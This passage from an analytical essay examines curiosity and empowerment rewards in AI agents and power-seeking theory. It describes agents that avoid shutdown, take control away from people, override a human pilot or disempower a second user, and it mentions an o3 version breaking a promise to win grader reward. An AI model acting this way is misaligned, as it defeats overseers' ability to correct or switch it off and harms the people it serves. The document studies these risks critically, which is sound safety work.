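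None of these requires an agent to have invented its goals. A machine could get all its goals from its designers and still satisfy the condition on agency. Only self-reflection involves control over goals, because it includes the ability to change oneself after evaluating what one is. This is close to Totschnig's position and more lenient than Warren's wording, since an agent could start out wholly under its designer's influence and still qualify.

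Ward (2025) found mixed evidence about language models. The models sometimes outperformed people on tests of understanding others' beliefs, but small changes in the prompt could alter the results. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) use a different pair of criteria, sentience and the capacity for self-governance, which they say legal and philosophical writers usually cite. They judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria.

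The simpler curious machines fall far short of each of these standards. The Playground robot was good at improving its predictions on one play mat, but it had no language, no understanding of others and no knowledge of itself.

### The six kinds of system compared

The first table applies the four questions about reward to one example of each kind.

| System | Who wrote the reward? | What does it measure? | What can the agent change? | How did people judge success? |
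|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground robot (learning progress) | Engineers | Fall in prediction errors | How much it earns, by learning | More complex activities over time |
| Random network distillation (novelty) | Engineers | Unfamiliarity of pictures | How much it earns, by exploring | Game score and rooms visited |
| Boxes agent (searched reward) | A search among options that people chose | Hunger and the state of the boxes | Which rewards it meets, not their size | Meals eaten |
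| Climbing agent (empowerment) | Engineers | Positions within reach | How much it earns, by rebuilding its world | What it built and whether it survived |
| Joystick robot (self-set goals) | Engineers wrote the template, and the robot picked the goal | Distance from the chosen result | The goal, but not the rule for choosing it | Range of results produced |
| Island agents (language models) | No reward during the run; earlier training and a file shaped them | Nothing fixed during the run | Its notes and its reading of the file | Signs of play and later skills |

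The second applies the accounts of agency and motivation to the same examples. "Evaluates" refers to Butlin's conditions for a good or bad feeling, leaving consciousness aside.

| System | Has learned goals | Approves of its motives | Can revise its final aim | Evaluates | Maintains itself | Under nobody's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground robot | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | No | Arguably |
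| Random network distillation | Yes | No | No | Not through its bonus | No | Arguably |
| Boxes agent | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No | Arguably |
| Climbing agent | No | No | No | Possibly | In part | Arguably |
| Joystick robot | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful | No | Arguably, unlike Voyager |
| Island agents | Probably | Unknown | In part | Unknown | No | Arguably, unlike a chatbot at work |

The systems differ most in whether they can revise their aims. Five of them have a formula or a list of values that they cannot reinterpret, whatever they learn. These include both the joystick robot, which picks thousands of goals, and the boxes agent, which picks none. The island agents had only a description in words, and thirteen copies of the same model interpreted it quite differently.

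## Whether intrinsic rewards make an AI seek power

A machine that cannot revise its aims may still act against the people who set them. Many researchers fear that advanced AI will do so by seeking power, meaning that it will try to gain or keep the means to achieve many different ends. It might seek power as a step towards another goal or for its own sake, and intrinsic rewards could lead to either. A curious machine might seek power to secure the time and equipment it needs to keep learning, while a machine rewarded for its own empowerment would have control as its only aim.

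### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents of very different kinds are likely to pursue some of the same goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with so many final goals. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

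Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it enters room A and stays there permanently. If it turns right, it reaches a landing, where it chooses room B or room C and stays there permanently. Its designer assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three rooms in some order, and the robot acts only to maximize its average reward over a very long time.

| Room with the highest reward | Number of ways to assign the rewards | Best turn |
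|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Left |
| B | 2 | Right |
| C | 2 | Right |

Turning right is best under four of the six possible reward functions. If 99 rooms lay behind the right turn, it would be best under 99% of the possible reward functions. This is because there are more places on the right where the highest reward could be, not because the robot likes landings or having a choice.

If room A stands for being switched off, the count stays the same, so most reward functions favour avoiding that room. Similarly, a Pac-Man player who runs into a ghost can reach only one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are unlike the game's real score.

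The proof works by swapping rewards. If left is best under a reward function, exchanging the rewards of rooms A and B moves the highest reward to the right. Every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right, so those that favour left cannot be in the majority. Turner and colleagues extended this argument to environments where actions have uncertain results.

They also defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

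POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the best discounted return available from state s under a given reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor. The fraction in front converts a total into a figure per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose among n states and stay in the best one has a power of n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 0.9 for nine. Empowerment, by comparison, does not depend on how much any goal would benefit.

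### What the theorem assumes

The result holds under fairly narrow conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The outcomes behind one choice include a matching copy of the outcomes behind the other.
- For the results about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that cared only about its next reward would have no general reason to prefer the landing to room A.

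*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones. The theorem also gives equal weight to every way of reassigning the rewards, whereas designers choose reward functions with some care, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns where agents end up, not the route they take, and in some environments gaining power first is a detour for most reward functions.

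Curiosity fits these conditions badly. In the theorem, each state has a fixed reward, but a novelty bonus shrinks with every visit. An engineer could include the whole visit history in the state, but then no state would ever repeat and the number of states would have no limit.

A curious agent may still have a simpler reason to avoid being switched off, since it learns nothing while it is off. Turner and colleagues note that avoiding death in Atari games helps with curiosity as well as with finishing the game. But this reason weakens as the reward still to come shrinks. If an agent is rewarded for learning progress and has nothing left to learn, it would earn zero whether it was on or off.

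To seek power as a means, an agent must also value a step for what it makes possible later. Dung treats this as the minimal form of planning. Most reinforcement learning systems can learn to do this, but the Playground robot could not.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few people try to become one, because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses this example to separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would be useful to an agent that had it. The second is that seeking power is rational for the agent, and only this claim can be used to predict what the agent will do.

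Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Gallow gives each complete way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia wants it, without favouring any outcome in advance. An outcome includes how Sia reached it, so if she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may dislike a plan that interrupts her calculations to seize a power station.

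In a single choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being her choice, so none can have more than a 50% chance. Gallow does find three biases:

- Sia tends towards options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, her strong likes and dislikes partly cancel out. An option with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.
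- She tends to protect her present desires from change.
- She tends towards options that give her more choices later.

The third bias applies in the fork. Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense, although the two can overlap. A diner who picks the restaurant with the longer menu has more choices later but no more power over anyone. Gallow finds no bias towards survival or resources as such, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

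Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He drops the assumption that rewards arrive step by step and considers any agent that maximises its expected satisfaction with the final outcome. He finds that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a fleet of ships or a seat in parliament gives an agent more power probably depends on whether its goal requires ships or laws. Tarsney finds the prediction that agents will seek power more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An option from which an agent could bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's goal, provided that the agent sacrifices nothing it values to get there.

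*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines what an AI would give up by seeking power. Agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. To predict that an AI will disempower humanity, someone must show both that power would serve many of its goals and that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept them.

The mathematics of the fork still holds, but these criticisms limit what it can predict. They apply equally to curious agents and to agents rewarded for a task. Whether a curious agent would seize a laboratory depends on how far ahead it plans, what it would lose by trying, and whether it has any goal besides learning.

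### Power as an end

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment seeks control because its reward measures control, so no theorem is needed to show this. The robot on the grid normally leaves a corner for open ground, where it has more empowerment. But it would have none if it were switched off, so it will go to the corner if that is the only place out of reach of someone coming to switch it off.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot much like this. A safety system shut it down whenever it came within a set distance of a person. The robot's empowerment was therefore zero within that distance and lower than usual just beyond it, because the person might step closer. A robot seeking to maximize its empowerment would keep away from the person. If it could predict that the person was about to walk to the upper left, it could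 safely come closer from the lower right.

Guckelsberger and colleagues built a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game in which the player could shoot arrows. The companion's model of the player gave every possible action equal probability, including shooting the companion, so the companion never stood in the player's line of fire. The designers reduced this tendency by having the companion assume that the player would not kill it. This made it more sociable but would have put it in danger if the assumption had been false.

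Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared thing is limited. If a person fully controls where a robot stands, the robot has no control over its own position. A robot that maximises its own empowerment therefore has a reason to take control away from people, even without hostility towards them. It could also have a reason to stay near people who repair it. Both effects depend on how far ahead the robot looks and on what its designer chose to measure. A robot that measures only its position, for example, has no reason to acquire money.

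### The universal agent

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that even agents built to maximise ordinary reward end up seeking control for its own sake. They study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, which is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, updates the probability of each as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. No real computer could run AIXI. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own future actions, so it does not have to search through all possible plans.

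Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that penalises the gap between its predictions of its own actions and the best possible policy. They then show that the same gap appears in the formula for an estimate of empowerment:

estimated empowerment = I − D

where I is the agent's true empowerment and D is the gap. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and the estimate rises to its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that its search for power comes from curiosity as well as from the usefulness of power for getting reward.

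Much of the mathematics was already known. An earlier proof showed that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, provided the true environment is among those Self-AIXI considers. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that their extra term does not change this result. The link to the empowerment formula follows from how they define the formula's parts.

Interpreting a rise in an agent's estimated empowerment as power-seeking is doubtful, because the estimate can rise without the agent gaining any control. For example, if the agent's true empowerment is 3 bits and the estimate is 2, closing the gap raises the estimate to 3 but leaves true empowerment unchanged. To show that the agent seeks control, one would need evidence that it moves to places where its true empowerment is higher.

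The paper does give an example of such a move. An agent must choose between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both offer the same short-term reward. An agent that wants only reward might not care which it enters, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions. This is correct, but the example assumes the preference it is meant to explain. The paper reports no experiments. It reasonably warns that an AI scientist working purely out of curiosity could come into conflict with people, but its equations do not establish this.

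### When curiosity destroys the agent

Curiosity can also make an agent lose power. Most theory in reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens without that assumption.

They considered agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as anything could from their position. An agent can have this guarantee only if it never stops testing alternatives, because an action that has been useless a thousand times might bring reward the next time. They also assumed that the environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

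Under these conditions, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because in the real world such an agent must have lost many other abilities too. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen.

Caution does not help, because small risks add up. If a robot has a 1% chance of pressing a fatal button on each day it can reach the button, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 such days and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The agents in the theorem may explore less and less often, but never rarely enough to remove the danger. A trapped agent still satisfies its guarantee, since no other behavior could do better from inside the trap.

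The theorem covers Inq, an agent that *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to go on it. The theorem does not cover agents without the guarantee, which include every agent in practical use, and it gives no date by which the accident will happen. It does show that no agent can explore thoroughly enough to succeed in every environment while also staying safe.

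Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor. Mentee is still curious, since it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does, but the mentor decides which risks to take. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help.

### A maximally curious AI

The theorem applies to any event that the agent could cause and observe, including ones that would be disastrous for people. This is a problem for a proposal Elon Musk made when he launched his company xAI in July 2023. He suggested that the safest AI would be maximally curious and try to understand the universe. He argued that it would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an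 AI with a moral code, since someone would have to decide whose code to use.

The argument has some merit. Turner and colleagues' theory suggests that most goals give a robot a reason not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Humanity would be far harder to replace than a vase, and an agent that wanted to study people would have good reason not to destroy them until it had finished.

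Critics, including the writer Scott Alexander, soon objected that an AI could be interested in people and still confine them, experiment on them or keep only a few. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, for example, but they breed them in bottles and damage their genes to see what happens. People would also have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make with the same land and energy, which is a much higher standard than being more interesting than Mars.

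The proposal also leaves open what "curious" means, and the rewards that engineers have used under that name would treat people differently:

- A reward for prediction error would favour people at their least predictable, so an agent might do well by provoking them.
- A reward for learning progress would lead an agent to lose interest in people as it learned to predict them.
- A novelty bonus would favour situations the agent had never seen, including wars and epidemics.

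None of these signals includes a term for the people's well-being. An engineer could add one, but the protection would then come from that term rather than from the signals themselves, and someone would again have to define well-being.

In late 2025, Musk was still saying that an AI should value curiosity, along with truth and beauty. The mission of xAI, which SpaceX took over in February 2026, is still to understand the universe. xAI's formal safety policy, published in August 2025, uses more conventional measures, such as limits on how often a model may answer dangerous requests or give dishonest answers in tests.

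### Rewarding an AI for people's control

If an agent that values its own control is dangerous, an engineer might reward it for increasing a person's control instead. Salge and Polani proposed combining three quantities, loosely modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics:

- The person's empowerment, so that the robot protects people and keeps out of their way.
- The influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses, so that the robot stays within reach and responds predictably.
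- The robot's own empowerment, so that it keeps itself working.

In one simulation, a laser that was harmless to the robot blocked a person's path. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, so a robot with this reward would move there and let the person pass, but only when the person was close enough to use the gap. Nobody had to tell the robot about lasers or where the person wanted to go.

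The engineers still have to weigh the three quantities against each other. In the dungeon game, the companion combined several of them and saved itself from an enemy before it rescued the player, who could survive a hit. This may have been in the player's interest, since a dead companion could not help. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot which looked far enough ahead would need only the first quantity, because it would have to stay in working order to protect people later. But the robot would then be preserving itself as a means of protecting people, and it might resist being switched off so that it could keep protecting its owner.

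In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued that increasing people's empowerment is almost all that a safe AI would need to do. His argument applies instrumental convergence to people's goals. Wealth, health and knowledge help with nearly any long-term goal, so an AI could serve people without knowing what they value.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objected that people want fun and freedom from suffering as ends in themselves. An AI that cared only about their options would want them to gather resources and never spend them. He also asked how the formula would distinguish between two cases that both leave a woman with more control. In one, the AI earns money on Monday and gives it to her on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing her into being hungrier for power, and from Tuesday onwards she earns more money herself.

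Cannell accepted that present enjoyment conflicts with future options, and suggested that the AI learn people's values for the short term and use empowerment for the long term. On brainwashing, he replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself. That answer is weak because it only shows that brainwashing is inefficient, not that it is wrong, so the AI would have no objection to it in a case where it worked.

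People sometimes want to give up options, as a tourist does by boarding a submarine until it surfaces. In 2020 Du and colleagues trained a co-pilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft on the moon, with a reward for the pilot's empowerment. When they gave this reward too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more options than one that has landed. A longer planning horizon might have helped, since a craft that hovers until its fuel runs out will crash. But a co-pilot with a long horizon could still keep people from committing themselves in other situations.

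Later experiments have had better results with one person at a time. In 2024 Myers and colleagues found a more practical way to estimate a person's influence, and their assistants did better than earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooking game. In 2025 many of the same researchers trained a language model to write only the predictable part of a programmer's next piece of code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to the comparison assistant 78% of the time.

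An assistant that helps one person can harm another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, showed this in grid worlds that an assistant shared with two people. Assistants rewarded for one person's empowerment could greatly reduce the other's influence and success. An assistant might, for instance, clear crates from its user's path by pushing them into the other person's. Rewarding it for both people's empowerment reduced the harm, but its user then did less well. This follows from Salge and Polani's point that when people share control, one person's gain is partly another's loss. A reward for human empowerment therefore needs a rule for dividing control among people, which information theory does not provide.

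### Defiance without independence

A machine can defy people by following the reward signal its designers wrote, so defiance alone doesn't show that it has a will of its own. This differs from a toddler's first refusals, which do show that she wants something her parents don't. The co-pilot that refused to land defied both the pilot, who wanted to land, and its designers, who wanted it to help. It hovered because those designers had rewarded it for keeping options open. The robot that keeps away from people does so because its designers gave it both a safety shutdown and a reward for control. The late version of o3 that broke its promise when it believed the grader would reward this was doing something similar.

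Whether a machine obeys or defies is a poor guide to whose motives it is acting on. To tell whether its defiance comes from its own motives, someone would have to check whether its reward and training already explain it. They completely explain the co-pilot's defiance. If a robot rewarded for empowerment let itself be switched off, that would be harder to explain than if it resisted, though it might only have made a mistake in its predictions.

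Power also affects self-motivation by reducing people's control over an AI. A robot that prevents people from switching it off, for example, has escaped much of what Warren called direct external control. But it is still subject to something like genetic control, because it did this in pursuit of the reward it started with.
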